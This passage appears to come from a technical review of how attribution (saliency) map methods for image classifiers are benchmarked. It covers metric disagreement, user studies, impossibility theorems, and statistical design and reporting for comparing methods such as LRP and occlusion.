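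Gevaert and colleagues also found that most metrics had a low α, meaning that the order of methods varied a lot from one photograph to the next. In a worked comparison on ImageNet, Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP (their name for DeepLIFT SHAP) on most of the selected metrics, but lost clearly on one that deletes superpixels and on one that counts how many pixels must be removed to change the prediction. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) found similar unreliability in metrics for maps that explain a model's uncertainty, though only on handwritten digits and wine data.

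### Opposite orders from deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion use the same ranking of pixels, so one might expect them to agree. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, compared six methods on CIFAR-10 and found nearly opposite orders. Their results for an ordinary ResNet-18, with a third metric of their own, were:

| Place | Deletion | Insertion | EvalAttAI |
|---|---|---|---|
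| 1 | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
| 2 | SmoothGrad | Plain gradient | Plain gradient |
| 3 | Input times gradient | SmoothGrad | Input times gradient |
| 4 | Guided backpropagation | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
| 5 | Plain gradient | Input times gradient | Guided backpropagation |
| 6 | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |

The rank correlation between deletion and insertion is −0.83, and it is also strongly negative on the two other networks tested. Grad-CAM was the only method worse than random under deletion and the only one better than random under insertion.

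Nielsen and colleagues blame the disagreement between deletion and insertion on the unnatural images that both tests create. The texture of the maps may also contribute, because deleting scattered pixels damages the whole image, while inserting them on a blank background shows little of the object. Solid patches would have the opposite effect. Nielsen and colleagues also stopped each test at 45% of the pixels. They took Grad-CAM from the first convolutional layer instead of the last, so its last place under deletion may not apply to ordinary Grad-CAM.

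The reversal doesn't appear in every study. When Schinagl and colleagues compared methods on ViT-B/16, deletion and insertion ranked seven of them in almost the same order, with Grad-CAM last on both. Their comparison used ImageNet photographs, averaged over three reference inputs and included different methods, and any of these could explain why the rankings didn't reverse.

The EvalAttAI metric repeatedly adds a small multiple of the attribution map to the image, instead of removing pixels, and records how far accuracy falls. The plain gradient is by definition the direction in which the output changes fastest, so this test favours it, much as region perturbation favours occlusion. The success of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on this test is therefore not independent support for either method.

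### Other networks and datasets

In 2024, Duan, Li and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, kept the metric fixed and changed the setting. Their benchmark, Meta-Rank, compares eight attribution methods on six convolutional networks and four datasets. It removes pixels in both orders, most important first and least important first, which makes 26 test cases in all. They call two rankings strongly correlated if the correlation exceeds 0.8:

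| What changed | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The order of removal | 0 of 9 |

The only two strong correlations between networks were on food photographs, so no two networks ranked the methods very similarly on ImageNet. Using ROAD in four of the test cases also produced no strong correlations. However, rankings stayed almost the same from epoch 100 to epoch 200 of a single training run.

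Duan and colleagues combine the 26 rankings into one leaderboard. If method p beats method q in a fraction P of the cases, their scores should differ by

κ_p − κ_q = log(P / (1 − P))

Input times gradient comes first with 2.32, followed by integrated gradients with 2.07. With natural logarithms, a gap of 0.25 corresponds to winning about 56% of the cases, so the lead is small. This order also conflicts with the in-domain score of Hesse and colleagues, on which input times gradient did far worse than integrated gradients on ResNet-50.

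Klein and colleagues are more optimistic in LATEC, reporting that rankings usually carry over between datasets of the same type and between most networks. Their results conflict with Meta-Rank partly because of what counts as consistent. With eight methods, swapping two that are three places apart lowers the correlation to 0.79, just below the limit for "strong". Klein and colleagues mostly compare ranks averaged over many metrics, which smooths out changes on any one of them. LATEC also includes LIME and Kernel SHAP, which almost always rank near the bottom and so make any two rankings look more alike.

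LATEC has two exceptions to its own rule, LRP and the activation-based methods. For robustness on images, Grad-CAM tied for first among 14 methods on the convolutional networks but tied for 12th among 17 on the transformer. The plain gradient rose from sixth to a tie for first. Nishankar and colleagues also found activation-based methods much less robust on transformers with global attention, so the two benchmarks agree on this point. Their conclusion that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably transfer to transformers seems to conflict with LATEC. However, their newer benchmark also includes transformers with local or linear attention, which LATEC's steadier results don't cover.

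Expected Gradients, the most consistent winner in LATEC, did less well in two other comparisons. Klein and colleagues treat it and GradientSHAP as one method, but in the stability suite by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, GradientSHAP was less stable than integrated gradients under noise. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Expected Gradients had the second-lowest share of attribution inside ImageNet-S masks on both networks. Reveal-IG was first or second on every metric in that comparison, so metrics can agree. However, Reveal-IG's developers chose the metrics and the competing methods, most of which were variants of integrated gradients.

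### Stability of a model and method together

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, published in July 2026, bases its argument on how much the areas highlighted in chest X-rays overlapped before and after fine-tuning. With LayerCAM, the overlap was 0.777 for InceptionV3 and 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, the order reversed, with InceptionV3 at 0.643 and DenseNet201 at 0.690. A third network, ResNet50V2, had the lowest overlap with both methods.

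The claim goes further than the experiment supports. Fine-tuning changes the network, so some of the movement may accurately reflect that change, and the experiment did not alter any images. The averages also give more than half the weight to tuberculosis, which made up only 4.2% of the test images. But the principle fits the ImageNet results, where Grad-CAM's lead over integrated gradients under noise was much smaller on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50.

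### Does one family beat another?

Grouping LATEC's mean robustness ranks for images by family gives:

| Family | Best method | Worst method | Family average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based (4 methods) | 4.2 | 9.8 | 7.0 |
| Attention-based (3, transformer only) | 6.5 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| Propagation-based (4) | 7.7 | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| Activation-based (3) | 6.5 | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| Perturbation-based (3) | 9.0 | 14.5 | 12.7 |

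Excluding the perturbation-based methods, the family averages differ by less than three ranks, while methods within the gradient-based and activation-based families differ by more than five. The perturbation-based average is low because of LIME and Kernel SHAP, which were run with 10 samples. Occlusion, the third perturbation-based method, has a mean rank of 9.0, the same as the propagation-based average.

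Methods that share a theory can also produce different results. Expected Gradients, DeepLIFT SHAP and Kernel SHAP all approximate Shapley values, but their mean robustness ranks are 4.2, 7.7 and 14.5. For faithfulness on the convolutional networks, they ranked first, second and 13th of 14. The small sample probably explains much of Kernel SHAP's poor performance, but not the gap in robustness between the other two.

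A method's formula and the coarseness of its maps seem to predict its results better than its family does. Integrated gradients, input times gradient and DeepLIFT come from two families, but their ranks in LATEC were strongly correlated, as one would expect from their closely related formulas. On ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, which both produce coarse maps, did well on some metrics where DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients, which produce finer maps, did badly. On other metrics, the pattern was reversed.

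Metrics can reasonably disagree if they measure different things. For example, a map can change little in absolute terms but a lot in proportion, and a user may care about only one of these. The disagreement therefore doesn't discredit the individual metrics, but it does rule out a general ranking of method families. In LATEC, the plain gradient, a gradient-based method, is more robust than Grad-CAM, an activation-based one, on the transformer but not on the convolutional networks. A claim about which is more robust therefore needs to name the methods, the network and the metric.

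## Do higher scores make maps more useful to people?

People use attribution maps for tasks such as deciding whether to accept a prediction, working out how the classifier will treat other images, or finding out whether it has learned a shortcut. If a metric predicted how well maps support such a task, that would be a good reason to prefer it to metrics that disagree with it. Several studies have therefore given people maps and measured how well they did these tasks.

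### Spotting wrong predictions

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether a ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small area that best supports the class. Others saw a control map from a program that highlights the most conspicuous object without using the classifier, or the three most similar training images of the predicted class. The network was right about a third of the photographs and wrong about another third. The rest carried small changes designed to fool it. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements:

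| Shown besides label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Control map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of map did not differ significantly, but similar training images helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM or the control map did. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either extremal perturbation maps or similar training images than with nothing extra.

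Maps looked more helpful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how common they are in ImageNet. People with maps then reached up to 88.8% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the classifier's confidence. But the control map also helped, so much of the gain may come from drawing attention to the object, regardless of which parts of the image the classifier used.

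The same study correlated people's accuracy with three localisation scores, using 150 correctly classified photographs from each dataset. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.22 for box overlap and 0.21 for the pointing game. For Grad-CAM on dogs and for extremal perturbation on both datasets, every correlation was between −0.12 and 0.07.

These low correlations are weaker evidence against localisation scores than they look. Each compares photographs explained by the same method, so it doesn't show whether methods with higher scores help people more. The label was right for every photograph, so "accuracy" here measures only how often people accepted it. Only about two people judged each photograph with each kind of map, which makes the measured accuracy noisy. If people's true accuracy varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 10 points around a mean of 85%, even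 a perfect predictor of true accuracy would have a correlation of only about 0.38 with measured accuracy.

A much larger test from November 2026 avoids this noise by using no human participants. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) examined 303,768 decisions by each of two networks, at the training hospital and at sites in California and Vietnam. They measured how concentrated each decision's map was on the chest, then checked whether this measure helped to identify wrong decisions.

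Selecting findings by how concentrated their Grad-CAM maps were on the chest hardly helped to remove false ones. In Vietnam, 56.6% of the findings that a DenseNet-121 reported were false. Keeping the half with the highest confidence lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it only to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting by the map was slightly worse than keeping everything. Adding the map score to an error detector based on confidence never increased the rate at which correct decisions outranked wrong ones by more than about one percentage point.

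The target region was the whole chest, so a map highlighting the wrong lung could score as well as one highlighting the correct lung, though a radiologist might notice the difference. X-rays also differ from ImageNet photographs. Still, the result suggests that good localisation adds little to what the network's confidence already shows about a single prediction. This is consistent with *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), which reviewed 68 user studies and found no effect more often than a benefit. Maps also led people to agree with wrong predictions.

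### Predicting what the classifier will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether maps teach people how a classifier behaves. Participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and maps, then predicted its output for seven new images without maps. They did this three times. The study recruited 1,150 people and analysed 723 after screening, each of whom saw one kind of map. Usefulness is their accuracy divided by that of people who trained without maps, so 1 means no benefit:

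| Map | Husky or wolf | Two plant families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Input times gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy from about 62% to 82% on the husky classifier, which relied on the background. On leaves, which non-experts find hard to classify, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly. None of the methods helped with the foxes, two ImageNet classes that a ResNet-50 often confuses with each other.

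The six methods' rankings on huskies and leaves have a rank correlation of about −0.1, so no single ranking could have predicted usefulness on both, although the differences on leaves are small and may be partly chance. Colin and colleagues also computed a deletion score for each method on each dataset. The scores did not predict usefulness, and the relation was, if anything, slightly negative. Six methods and three tasks are too few to show that more faithful maps are less useful, but these results do not support choosing a map for people by its deletion score.

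They explain the fox result by saying that a map shows which regions the classifier used but not which features of those regions mattered. A viewer who sees a highlighted ear can't tell whether its width or its colour affected the classification. In support, they found that the highlighted regions of the two classes looked most alike in the fox task. The result covers only one pair of classes, so it doesn't show that maps are useless on ImageNet in general.

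Another possible reason is that the maps were suited to the wrong question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not Shih Tzu?" and points out that most metrics test only the simpler question. A map for "kit fox" can correctly highlight features that red foxes share. A map of the difference between the kit fox and red fox logits might have helped more.

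### Finding a fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier for sale. The median ratings were:

| Map | Sound classifier | Relies on the background | Trained on wrong labels |
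|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

In a separate automatic test, maps from all three methods did mark the background when the classifier depended on it. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, but some still recommended the classifier. Participants rejected the wrongly trained classifier more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predicted labels were wrong. A classifier that uses a shortcut can predict the right labels, and people then need the map most because they have no wrong labels to alert them.

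In a follow-up with 200 people, reported in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) warned half the participants about possible shortcuts and showed one group only the classifier's predictions. That group gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4, whether or not they had been warned. With SmoothGrad the median was 3 in both cases, though the difference was statistically significant only for people who had not been warned. The paper calls the maps ineffective because no group's median rating amounted to a rejection. A fall from 4 to 3 is some help, but not enough to keep a faulty classifier off the market.

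Maps also highlighted a feature that the classifier did not use. The same study pasted a tag onto images and measured each map's structural similarity to a mask of the tag. On dog photographs, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for a classifier that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that ignored it. A trigger test that used only the faulty classifier would not have revealed this problem.

### What newer user studies ask

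User studies from 2026 mostly gave participants different tasks. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) had 43 people name an object from a heatmap and a partly hidden photograph, then choose the clearest map. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 people maps for photographs with at least two objects and asked which class the model was focusing on. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students to rate whether a map gave enough information and whether it made them trust the classification.

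People could name an object from a neat cut-out made without the classifier, so success at the *MorphoSHAP* task may not reveal anything about the classifier. The two-object task is stricter, because a control map would be the same for both classes. But neither task requires people to notice that the classifier is wrong, and trust ratings can rise whether a prediction is right or wrong. Good results on these measures therefore can't overturn the mixed results on detecting errors.

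A study can be called "human-centered" even if no one in it uses the maps. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2026) compares a deletion-based score with regions that people marked on ImageNet photographs. This tests agreement with human annotations, much as a localisation score does.

### A limit that no reader can overcome

One might hope that training people to read maps would improve these results. For some questions and methods, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that it can't be guaranteed to help. Their argument has these premises:

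1. The reader wants to know how the output responds when a pixel changes by at most δ, for example whether it rises or falls.
2. The reader sees only the attribution, and the answer must be reliable for every network in some class, not just for typical ones.
3. The method is complete, so the attributions add up to the output for the image minus the output for the reference input (or its average over several references).
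4. The method is linear. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, a pixel's attribution depends only on its own function.
5. The reference value lies outside the range of the change, as black usually does.
6. The class of networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this for behaviour made up of straight lines.

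The reader's worst-case chance of being right about a rising network and their worst-case chance of being right about a falling one therefore add up to at most 1, the total that a coin toss achieves.

An example with one pixel shows why. The pixel has the value 1, the reference is 0, and the change is at most 0.1. Each network's output follows straight lines between these points:

| Network | Output at 0 | At 0.9 | At 1 | At 1.1 |
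|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Completeness gives the pixel an attribution of 0.5 in all three networks, but brightening it raises the output of A, leaves B unchanged and lowers the output of C. A reader who answers "rises" with probability q on seeing 0.5 is right about A with probability q and about C with probability 1 − q. If the output at 0 were 0.5, the attribution would be 0 for all three networks, although A and C would still respond to the pixel. Linearity extends the example to a pixel in a full-sized image, because the other pixels' functions can't affect its attribution.

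### Which methods the theorem covers

The theorem covers integrated gradients, Expected Gradients and SHAP. It gives no reason to trust or distrust the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME, Grad-CAM, occlusion or RISE, which are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a pixel. In the example, the gradients are 1, 0 and −1.

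This advantage did not appear in their image experiments. They trained ten networks on each of three datasets (handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10) and changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. SHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all did little better than guessing. On tabular data, the three methods outside the theorem sometimes did much better. The experiments did not include ImageNet, and people rarely ask about a single pixel, but the theorem also extends to groups of pixels.

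*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a separate, machine-checked theorem that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated.

### Asking the classifier directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to define the question precisely and then run the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as a pixel, and we want to detect an effect of size ε within a range δ. With n random queries, their test never raises a false alarm and detects the effect with probability of at least

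1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n

For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a probability of 92%. If L is 100, reaching 90% takes about 575 queries. The number of queries also grows exponentially with the number of pixels that may change together. For ten pixels, they estimate roughly 20,000 queries when L is 1. Trying every joint change to a large patch is therefore impractical, but narrower questions need far fewer queries. For example, replacing the snow behind a snowmobile with 20 other backgrounds takes 20 queries and shows how the classifier responds to those backgrounds, though the edited photographs may be unlike its training images.

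### How far this limits benchmark claims

The theorem does not invalidate the scores of integrated gradients on ImageNet, because those scores describe particular trained networks, while the theorem concerns the worst case in a large class. Many benchmarks also measure something different from what the theorem covers, since blanking a patch replaces its pixels with a reference value instead of changing them slightly. If the output is a sum of separate functions of the pixels, a complete and linear method predicts the effect of that replacement exactly, provided it uses the same reference. Interactions between pixels can make the prediction less accurate, and the in-domain single-deletion score measures how accurate it remains in a real network.

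The theorem does show that a good deletion score cannot guarantee how a classifier will respond to small changes. Even if integrated gradients correctly ranks a dog's ear as the patch whose removal lowers the "beagle" logit most, making the ear slightly darker could still raise the logit, lower it or leave it unchanged. A user can find out by darkening the ear and running the classifier again.

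## How should a new comparison be set up and reported?

Running the classifier on altered copies of a photograph answers one question about that photograph, but someone choosing a method for thousands of photographs still needs a comparison. Almost any result could support the claim "LRP localises better than occlusion on ImageNet classifiers", because it doesn't specify the LRP rule, the measure of localisation or the classifiers.

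### Fixing the claim

A testable version would be: "On ReLU convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K, LRP's mean GridPG score is at least 0.05 higher than occlusion's when both explain the logit at the input." The researcher should write this down, along with the planned analysis, before computing any test scores. The claim includes a margin of 0.05 because, with enough images, even a difference of 0.002 becomes statistically significant. It excludes transformers because LRP needs other rules there and is in effect a different method.

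Because the plan uses the same mosaics for ten networks of several designs, every photograph has to meet GridPG's usual probability threshold of 0.99 on all ten. DiFull can serve as a second test. Rao and colleagues calculate that it never takes more computation than GridPG, since the convolutional layers process the same number of pixels and the classification layers run at fewer positions (4 instead of 64 on VGG19).

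### Settings and controls

The researcher compares six settings of each method, such as six values of γ for LRP or six square sizes for occlusion, on 100 mosaics made from photographs that the main test doesn't use. Klein and colleagues instead tuned their methods by eye to avoid favouring any metric, but another laboratory can't easily repeat that. *Playing the Network Backward* picks one setting per method for localisation and another for faithfulness, then reports results for both on 565 test images. Reporting both would be useful here, because the LRP rule that does best on mosaics may do badly on faithfulness.

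Sampling methods such as RISE also need enough samples. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, describes how to find a stable setting by adjusting it step by step until the maps stop changing.

LRP's maps are finer than occlusion's, but averaging LRP's values over the squares that occlusion covers puts the two maps on the same grid. The researcher should report LRP's score both with and without this averaging, since positive and negative values within a square can cancel.

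The comparison also tests the control maps and copies of the networks with random weights on the same mosaics. In a random network, the "goldfish" logit has no special connection with goldfish, so the average score should be close to 0.25. A much higher score would suggest an error in the code.

### How many images?

Because both methods explain the same images, the researcher can subtract one score from the other for each image and average the differences. If these differences have a standard deviation s, a 95% interval of plus or minus h needs

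n = (1.96 × s / h)²

images. With s = 0.3 and h = 0.01, that is about 3,460 images, and an interval of ±0.02 needs only about 865.

Testing both methods on the same images can greatly reduce the number of images needed. Suppose each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8. The per-image differences then have a standard deviation of 0.19, and about 1,380 images are enough to estimate the mean difference to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Testing the methods on separate images would take about 6,900 images per method.

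The four scores from one mosaic are not independent, so the researcher should average their differences within each mosaic and count each mosaic once. With 1,000 mosaics and s = 0.3, the interval for one network is ±0.019. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) follows the same principle on ImageNet by resampling whole images, keeping the methods paired and giving every architecture equal weight.

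The number of images needed also depends on the measure. On the 565 images in *Playing the Network Backward*, the plain gradient on ViT-B/16 had an attribution share of 0.411 (interval 0.389 to 0.432) and a pointing game score of 0.361 (interval 0.322 to 0.402). The pointing game interval is almost twice as wide because each image can only be a hit or a miss.

*Extremal Contours* (2025) reported an attribution share on COCO photographs of 0.423 for integrated gradients and 0.514 for a mask-based method, but their intervals overlapped. Each interval extended about 0.06 or 0.07 either side, roughly what 100 images would give if the standard deviation across images were 0.3. An interval for the paired difference between the methods would have been more informative than a separate interval for each.

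### Why more images do not replace more networks

Testing five checkpoints gives a sample size of five, no matter how many images are used. If LRP wins on all five, a two-sided sign test gives p = 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625, which misses the usual 5% threshold. Six wins out of six give p = 0.031. Both figures assume that the networks are independent, but ResNets trained with the same recipe are hardly independent.

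A small example with invented GridPG scores shows how to split the variation:

| | Network A | Network B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Occlusion | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The methods' averages are 0.06 above and below the overall mean, and so are the networks'. Adding these two effects to the overall mean gives 0.86 for LRP on network A, but the actual score is 0.90. The 0.04 difference is the interaction between method and network. Squaring the three effects gives 0.0036, 0.0036 and 0.0016, so the method accounts for 41% of the variance, the network for 41% and the interaction for 18%.

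The interaction between method and network matters for the claim because LRP's lead is 0.20 on one network and only 0.04 on the other. The network's 41% doesn't affect the claim, since both methods are tested on the same networks.

The full experiment has more parts:

score = mean + family + method + setting + network + image + interactions + remainder

Each method belongs to one family and each setting to one method. A mixed-effects model estimates all the effects together and treats networks and images as samples from larger groups. To separate the effect of settings from that of methods, the researcher has to run several settings of each method in the main test, on at least some of the mosaics.

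For LRP's average lead over occlusion at fixed settings, with m networks and n mosaics, the variance is

V_network / m + V_image / n + V_rest / (m × n)

V_network measures how much the lead varies between networks, V_image how much it varies between mosaics in the same way on all networks, and V_rest whatever remains. If the corresponding standard deviations are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.22, the results are:

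| Networks | Mosaics | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.023 | ±0.065 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.022 | ±0.062 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.017 | ±0.039 |

Doubling the number of networks narrows the interval by 40%, while using ten times as many mosaics barely narrows it. Retraining one design several times also adds networks, but they only support claims about that design. *Feature salience* (2026), which tested attribution methods on images with and without watermarks, used five trained models for each training condition.

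Nishankar and colleagues faced this limit when they compared 11 methods on eight networks, using a test that counts each network as one observation. The average ranks of two methods, on a scale from 1 to 11, had to differ by more than 5.34 places to count as different. This threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of networks, so halving it would take 32 networks. They still found clear differences between methods in localisation, robustness and complexity. They found none in faithfulness correlation (p = 0.57), so the results don't support ranking the methods on that metric.

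### Families and many comparisons

A claim about families of methods needs several methods from each family, because each method is then one observation. Six methods can be divided into two labelled groups of three in 20 ways. With three propagation-based and three perturbation-based methods, the two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.10 even if one family takes the top three places. With four methods per family, it is 2/70 = 0.029 if one family takes the top four. Duplicates, such as LRP with the z-plus rule and excitation backpropagation, count as one method. To reach four per family, this plan could add DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation and contrastive excitation backpropagation to LRP, and RISE, LIME and Kernel SHAP to occlusion.

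Comparing every pair of eight methods on five metrics takes 140 tests, 28 for each metric. If no methods differed, about seven tests would still be significant at the 5% level. The researcher should therefore name LRP against occlusion on GridPG as the main test in advance and correct the others for multiple comparisons.

Holm's method does this by sorting the p-values and comparing the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, stopping at the first failure. For three tests with p-values of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.03, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three pass. Only the first would pass a plain Bonferroni correction, which uses 0.017 for every test.

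Sometimes there are too few observations for pairwise tests. For this reason, *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, gives only rankings for some of its results.

### What it costs

Running 1,000 masks on each of the 50,000 validation images takes 50 million forward passes. A gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass per image. At 1,000 forward passes a second, the masks take about 14 hours and the gradient maps a few minutes. With 3,460 images, the masks take just under an hour, so there is little reason to use the whole validation set.

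Mosaics require more computation. A 16-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time, the setting that Rao and colleagues used at the input, has 55 × 55 = 3,025 positions on a 448 by 448 mosaic. Each pass returns the logits of all classes, so all four maps can use the same passes. For 1,000 mosaics and ten networks, occlusion needs about 30 million passes on images four times the usual size, while LRP needs at most 40,000 forward and 40,000 backward passes. Tuning occlusion could add another 18 million passes. "The same tuning budget" here means the same number of settings, since an equal amount of computation would be enough to test thousands of settings for LRP.

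Reusing published maps takes almost no work. Klein and colleagues released all 326,790 maps and 378,000 scores from LATEC. But these cover only 50 ImageNet photographs per network, so a 95% interval based on a standard deviation of 0.3 would be ±0.08.

### Software

Two Python libraries cover much of this work. Captum computes attribution maps, and Quantus scores them. Captum includes integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM and occlusion, according to its *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*. Its DeepLIFT implementation supports only the Rescale rule. Captum can also report how far an integrated gradients map is from completeness. Version 0.9.0 came out on 17 April 2026, according to the package index piwheels' page for *captum*. The visual interface, Captum Insights, ended with version 0.8.0.

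Quantus' *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations* lists more than 35 metrics in six categories. Seven measure localisation, including the pointing game, attribution share and a mosaic score called Focus. According to the page, the metrics' original authors have not verified the code. Its example of a large evaluation averages the scores, but a paired analysis needs the score for every image.

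Quantus 0.6.0, released in July 2025, was still the latest version in October 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus* says this version replaced the code for five faithfulness metrics with faster implementations. For metrics with a random element, statistical tests showed strong agreement between the old and new code in more than 90% of cases. A study should therefore state which version it used. Quantus lists Python 3.8 to 3.11 and Captum requires 3.10 or later, so Python 3.10 and 3.11 suit both.

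The choice of library can change an attribution map. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) compared five methods across libraries on heart recordings. Four gave identical maps when the settings matched. Integrated gradients gave different maps in Captum and Zennit even with the same all-zero reference and 50 steps, possibly because the libraries space the steps differently. Rao and colleagues used Captum for gradient-based methods, Zennit for LRP and a third code base for occlusion and RISE, so anyone repeating their comparison needs all three.

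### The reporting checklist

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution maps. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. For the comparison of LRP and occlusion, the entries could be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Ten named checkpoints; logit of the target cell's class |
| 2. Features and display | 16-pixel squares; signed values summed over colours |
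| 3. Reference input | Grey fill for occlusion; none for LRP |
| 4. Meaning of absence | One grey square, with the rest of the image intact |
| 5. Path or sampling | Steps of 8 pixels; LRP rule for each layer |
| 6. Axioms | Neither method guarantees completeness at these settings |
| 7. Approximation and randomness | No sampling within either method; seed for drawing the mosaics |
| 8. Sanity check | Change in the maps when the weights are random |
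| 9. Faithfulness and stability | In-domain single-deletion score; max-sensitivity |
| 10. Known failure modes | Grey squares are unusual input; z-plus depends on how the network is written |

Item 9 requires at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, so a study that reported only GridPG would not comply. The list does not require studies to report the number of networks and images, the tuning budget or the control maps' scores, or to correct for multiple comparisons, but a benchmark should do all of this. It should also give intervals for its scores. One of the list's worked examples, integrated gradients on an ImageNet ResNet-50, gives an insertion score of 0.74 without an interval or the number of images.

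Sarpong and Commey also propose steps to take before reporting that two methods disagree. The researcher checks that both explain the same output at the same resolution, compares their reference inputs and definitions of absence, and measures each method's approximation error. The disagreement is substantive only if all of these match. LRP and occlusion can't match on reference inputs and definitions of absence, because LRP removes nothing from the image. The planned experiment can therefore establish which method localises better on mosaics, but not which one describes the network correctly when their maps differ.

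### The least evidence for each claim

| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| LRP localises better than occlusion on this checkpoint | Paired scores on the same images with an interval; settings tuned on other images; control maps |
| It does so on ResNet-50s in general | The same, on at least six independently trained ResNet-50s |
| It does so on ImageNet convolutional networks | The same, on networks of several designs, with an interval that treats networks as the sample |
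| The two methods localise equally well | An interval that lies entirely within a margin fixed in advance |
| Propagation-based methods localise better than perturbation-based ones | At least four distinct methods per family, on several networks |
| LRP is more stable | Realigned maps of altered images; scores for a constant map and for unrelated photographs |
| LRP is more robust in the worst case | Attacks designed for each method, with the same size limit and search effort |
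| LRP is more faithful | Two metrics that work differently, images the network can handle, and a randomised network |
| LRP helps people find shortcuts | People doing that task with LRP, occlusion, control maps and no map, on sound and faulty classifiers |
| This classifier used the snow in this photograph | The classifier's output after replacing the snow with several other backgrounds |
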